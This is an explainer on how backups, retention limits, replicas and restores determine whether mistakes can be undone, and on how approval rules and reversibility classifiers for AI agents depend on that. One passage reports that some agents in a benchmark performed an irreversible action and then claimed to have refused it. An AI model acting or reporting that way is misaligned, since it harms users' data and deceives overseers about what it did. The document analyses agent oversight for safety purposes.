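# How the ability to undo is lost: retention limits, garbage collection, failed backups and the oversight of AI agents

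## What has to be true for an action to be undone

In computing, to undo an action is to return a system to the state it was in before. A word processor can do this from a short history of edits in its own memory, but for a database, a file server or a company's cloud account, someone usually must have saved the earlier state beforehand, and someone must be able to restore it. Administrators have repaired accidents this way for decades. Saved states now also matter for the control of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks on its own, because developers often let an agent act without human approval when they believe a human could reverse the action.

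### A dropped table and the terms it needs

A small company keeps its customers, orders and payments in one database. Every night at 2:00, a scheduled job copies the whole database to storage rented from another firm, and it deletes each copy after fourteen nights. At 5:15 on a Tuesday afternoon, an employee clearing out test data drops the payments table, which deletes the table and every row in it. The bookkeeper notices at noon on Wednesday. The timing comes from an example in *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, a chapter in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database.

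The nightly copy is a backup, a copy of data kept apart from the original so that the original can be rebuilt. Its retention period, the time a copy or log is kept before a rule deletes it, is fourteen nights. The detection delay, the time between the mistake and someone noticing it, is eighteen hours and forty-five minutes. The job ran once more during that delay, so the newest backup, from 2:00 on Wednesday, lacks the payments table, and the company needs Tuesday's. If the company had kept a single copy and overwritten it every night, it would have no backup to restore the table from.

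A snapshot is a record of a system's state at one moment. It often sits on the same system as the live data and shares unchanged data with it, so it is quick to take and needs little extra storage. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2026), in *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a public draft from the US standards agency NIST, warn that a snapshot of this kind is often unusable once the data it refers to is unavailable. But their glossary describes snapshots as full copies, so an administrator cannot tell from the word alone what would survive the loss of a disk.

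PostgreSQL keeps a running record, called the write-ahead log, of every change to its data files. An administrator who has a backup of those files and an unbroken log from the start of that backup can load the backup, replay the changes in order, and stop at a chosen moment, such as 5:14 on Tuesday. This is called point-in-time recovery.

A checkpoint is a saved state of an AI agent's session or working files that the agent or its user can return to. (Database engineers use the same word for the point from which a crashed database replays its log.) If an agent had dropped the payments table, returning to a checkpoint might bring back the script it had been editing, but it would not bring back the table, which was never among its working files.

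Copies cost money to keep, and systems delete them in more than one way. Pruning deletes older copies to stay within a limit on number or space. If the company's rented storage filled up after ten copies and the job removed the oldest to make room, the company would have ten nights of copies instead of fourteen. Garbage collection automatically deletes data that a system classifies as no longer referenced or needed. PostgreSQL similarly reuses its old log files once it no longer needs them to recover from a crash, so an administrator who wants them for point-in-time recovery has to arrange for each one to be copied first. Soft deletion delays the loss by marking data as deleted but keeping it recoverable for a set time, as an email program's trash folder does.

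### Why a replica is not a backup

The company may also run a replica, a second live database that receives every change from the first within moments, so that the website stays up if one server fails. A replica doesn't protect against a mistaken instruction, because it carries out the instruction too, though people often take it for a better sort of backup. A command to drop a table reaches all replicas "nearly instantly", according to *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019), an account by engineers at GitLab, a large code-hosting service. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, says that corrupted rows also reach every copy, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

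A delayed replica is a partial exception. It applies each change after a fixed wait, which GitLab set at eight hours. In October 2018, a user deleted a label, which also removed its links to many issues and proposed code changes. Engineers paused the replica, let it catch up to just before the deletion, and then copied the label and its links back into the live database. The repair took 90 minutes.

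An eight-hour delay would not have helped the small company, because its replica would have dropped the payments table at 1:15 on Wednesday morning. Amazon's managed PostgreSQL service allows a delay of up to 24 hours, with a default of zero, according to AWS's *Configuring delayed replication with RDS for PostgreSQL*. A 24-hour delay would have left the bookkeeper a little over five hours to raise the alarm. The administrator could still have lost the table by promoting the replica, which means making it the main database, because promotion cancels the delay and applies all waiting changes at once, including the deletion. AWS also terminates delayed replicas during a major version upgrade, which removes the protection until the customer recreates them by hand.

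### The conditions for a working undo

For the company to get its payments table back on Wednesday, all of the following have to hold:

1. Something captured the earlier state before the mistake.
2. The copy still exists and is intact.
3. Everything needed to use the copy survives as well: the right software version, encryption keys, permissions and any logs it depends on.
4. The restore finishes while the result is still useful.
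5. The restore does not erase legitimate work done since the mistake.
6. No effect of the action has left the system.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give a similar list in *Can You Undo It?*, a study of which actions by AI agents can be reversed. For exact restoration, they require a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed state. To defend a claim that an action can be undone, they also require a verified way to recover and protection for later work. They don't list speed separately, but Chandramouli and Hibbard count a copy as satisfactory only if it supports timely restoration.

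Capture can fail even when an organization has backups, because some data may be newer than the last copy. In 2012 a faulty deletion program at Google Music removed about 600,000 audio tracks that users had not deleted. Google found 436,223 of them on backup tapes. The program had deleted the other 161,000 or so before they were backed up. Most of those were store-bought or promotional tracks, and the store still had copies. Google had to prompt users' devices to upload the rest again. The small company has a similar gap. Payments that arrived between 5:15 on Tuesday and noon on Wednesday had no table to go into, so the company can't restore them from a backup and will have to reconstruct them from its bank statements.

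Everything needed to use the copy must also survive, and this requirement is easy to underestimate. If the only key to an encrypted backup was on the lost server, nobody can read the backup, even if it is intact. Chandramouli and Hibbard say that, along with its data, an organisation must back up things such as software images, certificates, encryption keys, access lists and configuration files. They also include outside services that the restored system depends on, such as the one that manages its keys.

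A company can also have both a backup and a log but be unable to use them together. PostgreSQL's ordinary export tool writes a "dump", a logical description of the tables and their contents, which does not contain enough information for log replay. If the company's nightly job produces dumps, the latest state it can restore before 5:14 on Tuesday afternoon is the one from 2:00 that morning, even if the log is complete. With a copy of the underlying files, it could replay the log to reach 5:14, provided the log had been kept. According to PostgreSQL's manual, once a new backup of the files is complete, an administrator may delete all earlier log files, since the new backup does not need them. Doing so after Wednesday's 2:00 backup would make it impossible to restore the database to Tuesday afternoon. It would also make Tuesday's backup unusable, because restoring that backup requires the log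 written while the files were being copied. The manual advises keeping several sets of backups for such cases.

The most obvious restore returns everything to an earlier state, which puts later work at risk. PostgreSQL's log replay can only restore a whole installation, not a single table, so a company that returned its live database to 5:14 on Tuesday would recover its payments but lose every order taken since. The careful method is to restore onto a spare machine, extract the payments table and load it into the live database, as GitLab did with its label. In a small experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a table, let a later user add a row, and then undid the creation by dropping the table. The database matched its original state exactly, but the user's row was gone. When they restored whole text files after someone else had made a later edit, the restore erased that edit in all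 eight cases. A method that merged the two versions kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph, and stopped without changing anything when both edits touched the same line. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe for failures, so the results show that a restore that looks perfect can destroy work, but not how often this happens.

Restoring data from a copy does not undo effects outside the system. Suppose a script treats a missing payments table as an empty one and mails payment reminders to customers who have already paid. Restoring the table does not recall the mail. The company can apologise, which is a form of compensation, a further action that makes up for an effect without restoring the exact earlier state. If the mail had contained private account details, it is hard to see what would make up for that.

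### How much work a restore loses and how long it takes

Engineers set two targets for a restore. The recovery point objective is the amount of recent data an organisation accepts losing, measured in time back from the failure. The recovery time objective is how long it accepts being without a working system. With only nightly dumps, the small company can lose up to a day of work. Here it loses the payments entered between 2:00 a.m. and 5:15 p.m. on Tuesday, a little over fifteen hours' worth.

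Continuously copying the log can reduce the loss to minutes, but a database with few changes can lose more. PostgreSQL copies a log file only once it is full, normally at 16 megabytes. A small company might take hours to fill one, and would lose those hours of changes if the server were destroyed before the file was copied. The administrator can set a time limit that forces earlier copying, and a minute or so is reasonable according to PostgreSQL's documentation. GitLab's policy is to make full backups of its databases every hour and copy the log continuously, and to keep both for fourteen days for most databases.

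The more thorough a copy is, the less fresh it tends to be. In an illustration from Google, a change reaches a replica in seconds, exporting a snapshot of the database takes 40 minutes, and a full backup of the underlying file system takes hours. Organisations make slower copies less often, so restoring from one loses more of the recent work. The restore itself probably takes about as long as the backup did.

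The time to recover is roughly the time to fetch the backup plus the time to replay the log up to the chosen moment, which is also how GitLab defines it. In 2019 its engineers needed about five hours to fetch a backup of some two terabytes, and then had to replay up to a full day of log. The delayed replica needed no fetch, and replaying at most eight hours of log took 50 minutes. At that pace a day's log would have taken at least two and a half hours, so an ordinary restore could have taken a full working day. Google Music had to restore much more, 1.5 petabytes on over 5,000 tapes that trucks brought from other sites. The team returned the tracks on tape to their owners in just under seven days, including two lost to an unrelated failure. A music service can survive that delay, but a company that has to pay its staff on Friday may not be able to wait so long for its accounts.

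### Why the conditions lapse, and why nobody notices

An undo works only if every condition holds at the same time. A single condition can also depend on many parts, all of which must work. Google gives the example of a full backup made three years ago, followed by daily backups that record only what changed. A restore has to process more than a thousand backups in order. If each had a 99.9 percent chance of being readable, independently of the others, the chance that all of a thousand backups were readable would be about 37 percent.

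The conditions also change after the action is over. On Wednesday the company can recover its table. Two weeks later the retention rule will have deleted the last backup that contains it, and the recovery window, the time during which the mistake can still be undone, will have closed. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on the present state of its surroundings as well as on the action itself. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them with the browser's own restore command. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The browser may not fully explain the difference, because they operated Safari by a different method, but the same click was reversible in one setting and not in another.

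*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can change course in the middle of a task, instead sorts actions into classes by the structure of their effects. It gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which it treats as fixed by the agent's tools and known before the task begins. This is useful for planning because it helps to know which actions can never be undone. But a list of tools that includes a restore command can't establish that the command will find a usable copy when someone needs it.

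Lapses go unnoticed because normal operation never uses the restore path. The company's website uses the live database all day, so a fault there brings complaints within minutes, but the site never reads the backup. Google compares this to a light bulb that failed some time ago, which people discover only when they flick the switch. Regular restore tests are the main remedy. A delayed replica also helps a little if, like GitLab's, it constantly reads from the archived log, because damage to the archive then shows up as a replica that has fallen too far behind.

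Without such a check, even success messages can be wrong. PostgreSQL copies each finished log file to the archive using a command the administrator chooses, and it deletes or reuses the original once that command reports success. Suppose the company adds a second database server and mistakenly sends both servers' logs to the same folder, where the file names collide. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a common copying program, run with the option meant to prevent accidental overwriting, reports success in this case even though it has copied nothing. PostgreSQL then deletes or reuses the original file. The website and the nightly job keep running, and the company discovers the gap in the log when somebody tries to replay it.

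## How the oversight of AI agents relies on reversible actions

Developers of AI agents commonly require a person's approval for actions that would be hard to undo. An agent may read files, run tests or edit a draft on its own, but it has to ask before it deletes a database or emails a customer. The safety of this approach depends on the undo still working when somebody needs it, and developers usually judge whether it will before the action, from a general description of the tool.

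### How the approval rule works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives developers a sample instruction of this kind in its *Prompting best practices*. It encourages the agent to take "local, reversible actions", such as editing files, and to ask the user before any action that is hard to reverse, affects shared systems or could be destructive. Its examples of actions to ask about include deleting files, dropping database tables and sending messages. An agent that followed this instruction at the small company would have asked before dropping the payments table.

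An instruction leaves the decision to the model that is about to act, and models do not always hold back. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognise when not to act, reports that some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused it. A firmer design gives the decision to separate software, which receives each tool call (the agent's request to run a command or use an outside service) and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.

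Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions in the auto mode of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Tools that only read or search run freely. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control, which records successive versions of files. Everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the folder, goes to a second model that can block it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to turn to a person.

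Version control can restore only what somebody has recorded in it. If an agent overwrites a new file or other unrecorded work, version control has no earlier version to restore, though an agent checkpoint might. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the second model now receives the project's current version-control status before a command that could discard unrecorded work. This provides a small check on whether the work exists anywhere else.

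### Why people cannot approve every action

The main argument for the design is that human attention is scarce. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

In a more telling experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts, which looks like fatigue. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less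 careful, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product works.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, also argue that people who must constantly approve actions become habituated and consent superficially. They would have people focus their attention before the agent takes an action that is consequential and hard to reverse, involves high uncertainty, or affects people other than the user. On this view, a rule based on reversibility can strengthen oversight. If someone can undo a bad edit in a minute, letting the agent make it does little harm, and the person can spend the time judging the finished work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly concludes that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

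This argument is good as long as the undo works, but even a small failure rate weakens it considerably. Suppose that undoing a bad action takes an hour of work, and that losing the data for good would mean a thousand hours of work. If the undo fails 2% of the time, a bad action leads to an average of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1,000, or about 21 hours of work. A developer who assumed the undo would always work would have expected only one hour.

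Outsiders can seldom check how well an agent system recovers from mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Forty documents clearly showed how an agent gets access to its tools, and 37 clearly showed the records kept for monitoring. Only six clearly showed where a person or policy could stop the agent, and two showed how to recover from a mistake. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative. A system may also have safeguards that its documents leave out.

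### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi replace the vague word "reversible" with five classes that software can apply to each tool call. The last column of the table shows how many tools they placed in each class.

| Class | What it covers | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 |
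| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access or availability | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or make up for | Never act alone | 115 |

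R1 requires the three conditions for exact restoration described earlier (a full record, authority to write it back and no outside observer). These exclude some actions that people might casually call reversible. An audit log may record every old value, but an agent without permission to write those values back still needs a person's help. A message to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete it, because the recipients may already have read it.

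The most serious effect of an action determines its class, and the software treats any tool it does not recognise as R4. Some tools move to a lower class when the agent uses them in a narrow, safe way. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that writes, so Waghmare and Sufi don't accept the first word as proof that the command is read-only. The tested version of their software asks for approval at R2 and above, and leaves R0 and R1 to the existing rules of the agent's host program.

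The 536 tools come from 20 servers built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. About 62 percent of the tools only read. Of the 203 that change something, Waghmare and Sufi labelled 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible. The labels are draft judgements made with AI assistance, and they don't measure how often agents use each tool. If the labels are roughly right, most of the tools an agent may use unsupervised under this scheme are read-only, and reversibility exempts only about 15 percent of the tools that change something.

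### Disagreement about the labels

A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post lists four hints that makers can attach to their tools: whether the tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating the same call has no further effect, and whether it reaches beyond a closed system. By default, a tool without hints counts as one that writes, may destroy things and reaches the outside world.

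Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their classes. They assigned R0 to read-only tools, R4 to other tools that reach the outside world, R3 to the remaining destructive tools, and R1 to the rest. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 received a different class from the one in their draft labels, stricter for 85 and laxer for 33. For 61 tools, the difference would have changed whether the agent needed approval. Under the hints, 20 of these would have run without the approval that the draft labels required, and 41 would have needed approval that the draft labels did not require. Ten tools that the hints described as read-only were labelled R4 in the registry. The hints also cannot express compensation or record how long a saved copy will last.

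Comparing two sets of labels does not show which set is right, so Sufi checked 150 of the tools, including every one labelled R1 or R2, and rated 148 of them. Sufi's rating matched the draft label for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. The review was not independent, since Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. At least one proposal was wrong because it did not account for an option that let a search tool write to a file.

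The disagreement was concentrated in the middle classes. Sufi agreed with the labels of 28 of the 34 R0 tools and 30 of the 34 R4 tools, but only one of the 31 R1 tools. Sufi moved fifteen of the other R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. R1 tools let an agent change things without asking, so on a second look Sufi, one of the paper's authors, would have required approval for all but one of them. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. Those facts depend on where the tool is installed, and often can't be determined from its description.

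### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi then estimated when their software would have paused for approval in 2,158 recorded agent runs. The runs came from two public benchmarks, one on customer service and one on attacks. All used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 runs, the benchmark had planted malicious instructions in material the agent read. The other 1,209 were ordinary tasks.

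The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link it to a particular action in 29 of them. Their software would have paused before all 29 actions, while a simple rule that separates reading from writing would have paused before 18. This advantage had little to do with whether the actions could be undone. All 11 extra cases arose because the software treats a web request to an unapproved address as a possible leak once an agent has read data. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reads, the software also caught only 18.

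In the ordinary runs, the software would have paused 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That is nine more pauses than under the simple rule of asking before every write. Waghmare and Sufi had hypothesised that sorting actions by reversibility would reduce the number of approvals, but on these tasks it did not. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause. Many of the tasks were bookings, refunds and messages, which are hard to undo exactly. A coding agent that mostly edits local files would probably pause less often.

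They also simulated saving a copy of a private file before the agent added text to it, which moved the action down to R1. Of 59 such additions, 15 qualified, and all 15 files restored exactly. This removed one pause from the ordinary runs and 14 from the runs with planted instructions. The software still paused before all 29 actions that they had linked to an attack, so by that measure the lost pauses did not matter. But being able to repair an action doesn't make it more likely that the user wanted it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore say that reversibility should not replace limits based on authorisation or on how severe the harm could be.

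### Trying the undo commands

Running the undo commands exposed further problems. Some of the tests used Git, the most widely used version control system, in which a programmer records a version by making a "commit". The documented way to undo the agent's commit worked in the ordinary case. When the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the same command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. When a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, the command, which steps back by one commit, removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk.

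Undo failed for a different reason in SQLite, a small database program, because the agent's update tool made each change permanent before it returned. ROLLBACK, the standard command for cancelling a change, therefore had nothing left to cancel. Waghmare and Sufi had better results with a reverse update that restored the saved values only if the row still held the agent's value. It repaired the row and kept later edits to other rows, but did nothing if someone had since changed the same row.

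One such cautious rule, which restored a file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, preserved the later work in all eight cases where there was any, but it also left the agent's mistake in place in all eight. A person then has to sort out the two sets of changes, which takes some of the attention that the approval rule was supposed to save.

In the browser tests, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text when a closed tab was reopened, but not after the whole browser restarted. A draft that the page had saved to local storage after every keystroke survived the restart, unless the browser reopened with a different user profile.

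### Retention expiry left untested

In the file tests that relied on a saved copy, the test program itself made the copy just before the agent's edit. Waghmare and Sufi say they did not test retention expiry, crashes, changed permissions or simultaneous writes. The lack of an expiry test is a large gap for an approval rule, because the rule is applied before the mistake and people need the copy afterwards.

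To move an action down to R1 in their scheme by saving the earlier state, a developer must declare what the system will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. Before each call, the software requires confirmation that the save took place, and it returns the action to its original class if it did not. This is better than a permanent label, because a backup job that stopped working last month could not provide that confirmation. But the software doesn't make the copy itself, and it cannot check whether the declared period is long enough.

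Suppose the small company's agent saves a copy of the payments table before changing some old records, and a storage rule deletes the copy after one day. The agent makes a mistake at 5:15 on Tuesday afternoon. The action qualifies as R1, so it runs without approval. The bookkeeper could still reverse it at noon on Wednesday, but not on Thursday. The scheme requires the audit record to include a reference to the saved copy. On Thursday the record will still describe the action as restorable, even though the copy has been deleted.

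Waghmare and Sufi don't claim to have solved this. They conclude that the existence of an undo command is "an insufficient justification for autonomy".

### Calculating reversibility

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, calculate a score for each proposed action instead of looking up a label. An expert first writes down how the effects of each tool could be reversed. When the agent proposes a change, the software searches these rules for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and gives each step a score between 0 and 1:

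- An exact inverse scores *w*, the expert's confidence in the rule.
- A reversal that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds in the current database, and 0 otherwise.
- Compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* stands for a lasting cost such as a cancellation fee.
- An effect outside the system, or the use of something irreplaceable, scores 0.

The software gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step and refuses the action if that score is below 0.80. Compensation with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 would score 0.81 and just pass. If the undo also required recalling an email, the score would be 0.

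Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger models often did worse with the check than without it. The score of one of them, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the shop's tasks, probably because the software refused returns and exchanges that customers had requested.

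It isn't clear that the calculation helped, even where scores rose. In one comparison, Kang and colleagues accepted only exact inverses. The airline's rules contain none, so the software refused nearly every change. Scores still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. The researchers never ran the undo sequences, which they describe as a hypothesis about recovery rather than proof of it. They also didn't label the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so the results don't show how much damage the refusals prevented.

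The method's conditional reversals could still be useful because they depend on the current database, so the same action can pass one day and fail the next. An expert could in principle write a condition that requires a recent, tested backup, if the software had access to the backup system. In the experiments, it had access only to the customer-service records.

### Reversibility as a limit on changing course

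*Revisable by Design* treats reversibility as a limit on how well an agent can adapt when its user changes the instructions during a task. It sorts actions into four classes. It uses "idempotent" for actions that only read. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable actions can be made acceptable with some effort or expense, and irreversible actions cannot be repaired with a reasonable amount of either. The reversibility ratio is the share of an agent's available tools that fall into the first two classes. An agent with twelve tools, nine of which only read or have an exact inverse, has a ratio of 0.75.

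The central claim follows almost directly from these definitions: if an agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with its new instructions, it must compensate for that action however well it plans, and if the conflicting action is irreversible, it cannot fully satisfy the instructions. The practical method is to go back only as far as the earliest conflicting action that lacks an exact inverse, and to keep the work done before it. In simulated runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, 144 for each method tested, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps. Compensating for everything and starting again scored 3.17 and discarded an average of 11.41.

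This is an argument for giving agents reversible tools, because people can then redirect the agents easily. The ratio is a weaker guide to risk. *Revisable by Design* uses it to infer a minimum number of hard-to-undo actions to expect in a task, but that follows only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. An agent with three harmless tools and one that sends email has a ratio of 0.75 whether it sends one message or fifty. The simulation also assigned each tool its class in advance, so it couldn't include a case where an undo action stops working unnoticed. The paper's example of an irreversible action is deleting unique data "without backup", and whether a backup exists can change after the agent has received its tools.

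### Anthropic's estimate of irreversible actions

How much the approval rule can save depends on how rare irreversible actions are. In February 2026 Anthropic studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents made through its public API, and estimated that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. An estimated 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent had a person involved in some way.

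Claude classified each call using the call itself and its context, such as the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, but the staff validated the classifications against internal data where they could. Claude could not distinguish real actions from tests. It also often saw human involvement where there was none, so the figures for oversight are probably too high.

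Irreversible actions also look rarer because Anthropic counted calls rather than tasks. A long coding job with hundreds of file edits contributes hundreds of calls, while an agent that sends one email may contribute only a few. Software engineering made up almost half of the sample. If irreversible calls were spread evenly and independently, a task of 100 calls would have about a 55 percent chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many tasks would have none and some would have several.

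The low figure is consistent with Waghmare and Sufi labeling 21 percent of tools R4, since agents may call tools that read far more often than tools that send or delete. It also supports basing approval on whether an action can be undone. If only one action in 125 needs close attention, people have time to review it carefully.

A classifier that reads only an agent's command and the preceding conversation cannot establish that the action is recoverable. Suppose agents at two companies issue the same command to drop a payments table after identical conversations. One company has an intact backup from the night before, but the other's backup job stopped working in March, so only the first can get its table back. The classifier has the same information in both cases and cannot tell them apart. If the agents had listed the stored backups earlier in the conversation, the classifier would have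 their names and dates, but not whether anyone could restore them or whether they would still exist when someone noticed the mistake.

The 0.8 percent is therefore best read as an estimate of actions that are irreversible by nature, such as sending an email. The share that nobody could undo in practice may be larger. If one in fifty of the remaining calls changed data that had no working copy, the irreversible share would rise from 0.8 to about 2.8 percent.

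## Retention periods that end before the mistake is noticed

Even a complete, readable backup is no help if a retention rule deletes it before anyone notices the mistake. Hosted databases and storage services delete old copies after a period that the customer chose or accepted by default, and the default is often a week or less. People notice many mistakes within that time, but some go unnoticed for months.

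### How long the recovery window lasts

Suppose a system makes a copy every *I* days and keeps each copy for *W* days. When a mistake happens, the newest copy made before it may already be almost *I* days old, with little more than *W* − *I* days left. That copy is therefore certain to still exist only if someone notices the mistake within *W* − *I* days. More than *W* days after the mistake, the copy is certainly gone. Between the two limits, whether it still exists depends on how soon after the copy the mistake happened.

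The small company keeps each nightly copy for fourteen nights, so it has at least 13 days to notice a mistake. Its employee dropped the payments table a little over fifteen hours after the last copy, which leaves 13 days, 8 hours and 45 minutes. A company that made one copy a week and kept it for a week would have no guaranteed time, because if someone dropped a table just before the next copy was due, the last good copy would expire almost immediately.

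How many mistakes a retention period covers depends on how long people take to notice them. Suppose that detection delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days, so that an unnoticed mistake has the same chance of being noticed tomorrow however old it is. The chance that someone notices a mistake within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/20), so with daily copies the company can count on recovering from a share 1 − e^(−(*W* − 1)/20) of its mistakes. The table compares this with a second invented pattern that has the same mean, in which people notice half of all mistakes immediately and take 40 days on average to notice the rest.

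| Retention period | Recoverable, exponential delays | Recoverable, half noticed at once |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 26% | 57% |
| 30 days | 77% | 76% |
| 60 days | 95% | 89% |

The seven-day period does better in the second pattern because it covers every mistake that people notice immediately. But it covers only about 14 percent of the others, and a company used to quick, successful restores would have little reason to suspect this.

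Restoring files also takes time, and the copy has to last until the restore finishes. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* estimates that customers can restore about 10 million deleted files an hour, or a billion in about four days. Soft deletion keeps the deleted file itself, so *I* is zero, but with a seven-day retention period the owner of a billion deleted files has only about three days to notice the loss and start restoring them. Google Cloud advises a longer period for very large collections.

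### How long mistakes go unnoticed

Google studied 19 of its own data recovery efforts. The most common losses visible to users came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. The hardest cases involved small-scale corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks to months after the bug went live.

For soft deletion, Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common delays before final destruction. It reports that most account hijackings and data integrity problems are discovered within 60 days and concludes that the case for a longer delay may not be strong. That conclusion depends on what "most" means. If it means 95 percent, and the delays before discovery are exponentially distributed, the mean delay is about 20 days, as in the illustration. If it means just over half, the mean is about 87 days, and daily copies kept for a week would be sure to cover only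 about 7 percent of mistakes.

The figure also leaves out problems that nobody noticed. The small company may well take longer than Google to notice a mistake, because it has one bookkeeper, while Google has millions of users who complain when a song or a message disappears.

The faulty deletion program at Google Music first ran on February 6, 2012. A user reported skipped tracks on March 6, 29 days later, and the team at first investigated a streaming problem. An engineer found the cause on March 7. On March 8 the team learned the extent of the damage, which affected 21,000 users, and asked for the backup tapes. If Google had relied on daily copies kept for 30 days, the last copy from before the first run would have expired on March 6 or 7. A retention period therefore has to cover both the time before people notice a mistake and the time they need to work out what went wrong.

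Gradual losses are even harder to undo. If a bug deletes ten rows a minute for several weeks, no single copy has all the right data. The copy from before the bug lacks weeks of legitimate work, and each later one lacks more of the deleted rows. Engineers may have to restore each affected record to a different point in time and merge it with the current data.

Noticing mistakes sooner can help as much as keeping copies longer. Gmail runs programs that check its stored data for inconsistencies, most of them daily, and its developers count on finding out within 24 hours if a bug has introduced any. In the illustration, cutting the mean delay from 20 days to five would raise the share of mistakes covered by a seven-day period from 26 to 70 percent, close to the 77 percent that a 30-day period covers with a 20-day delay. But these checks use a significant portion of Gmail's computing resources,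 and Google says that most small, fast-moving teams don't have the resources to build and run a full system of them.

### When a restore needs several parts

If a restore needs several things, the recovery window ends when the first of them is lost. Suppose the small company kept its backups for 60 days but destroyed each encryption key a week after replacing it. A backup made just before a key change would be readable for only a week, and the company would pay to store the unreadable backup for another 53 days.

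Databricks, a platform for storing and analysing large tables, has a similar mismatch in its default settings. Each change to a table produces a new version, and a user can query or restore an old version if both its log and its data files still exist. According to Databricks' *Work with table history*, the log is kept for 30 days, but data files that the current version no longer uses are protected from deletion for only 7 days. A user could look up the table's history, see that someone deleted rows 20 days ago, and be unable to get them back.

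Databricks' *Remove unused data files with vacuum* explains that the files remain after the seventh day until someone, or a scheduled job, runs a cleanup command. An older version could therefore stay readable for as long as nobody ran the command. Recent releases refuse any query for a version older than the data-file setting, even if its files still exist. This prevents some lucky recoveries, but it also lets users see the real limit before an emergency. A customer who wants to query versions up to 30 days old has to raise the data-file setting to match the log's.

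Point-in-time recovery, which needs both a backup and a log, can fail in the same way. Google Cloud deletes old logs from Cloud SQL, its hosted database service, once a day, so keeping seven backups and setting log retention to seven days leaves between six and seven days of log. Google recommends keeping one more backup than days of log. The Enterprise Plus edition defaults to 15 days of backups and 14 of log, in line with this advice, but the Enterprise edition defaults to seven of each.

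Microsoft's Azure SQL Database makes this correction for its customers. It takes a full backup every week and keeps backups for up to a week longer than the period the customer set. In the formula's terms, it stores copies for up to *W* + *I* days so that the customer gets the full *W* days.

### Default periods of common services

According to AWS's *Backup retention period*, Amazon RDS keeps a database's automated backups for seven days by default if the customer created the database in the web console, but for only one day if they used the command line or the API. AI agents usually use the command line or the API, so a database that an agent sets up will probably keep its backups for one day unless the agent or its instructions specify a longer period.

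Neon and Supabase, two companies that host PostgreSQL databases, set different default limits for different plans, according to Neon's *History window* and Supabase's *Database Backups*. Neon's free plan keeps six hours of history, so the small company's payments table would have been lost for good at 11:15 on Tuesday night, more than twelve hours before the bookkeeper noticed. Neon's paid plans keep one day by default, which would have left the company a little over five hours to restore the table after the bookkeeper noticed.

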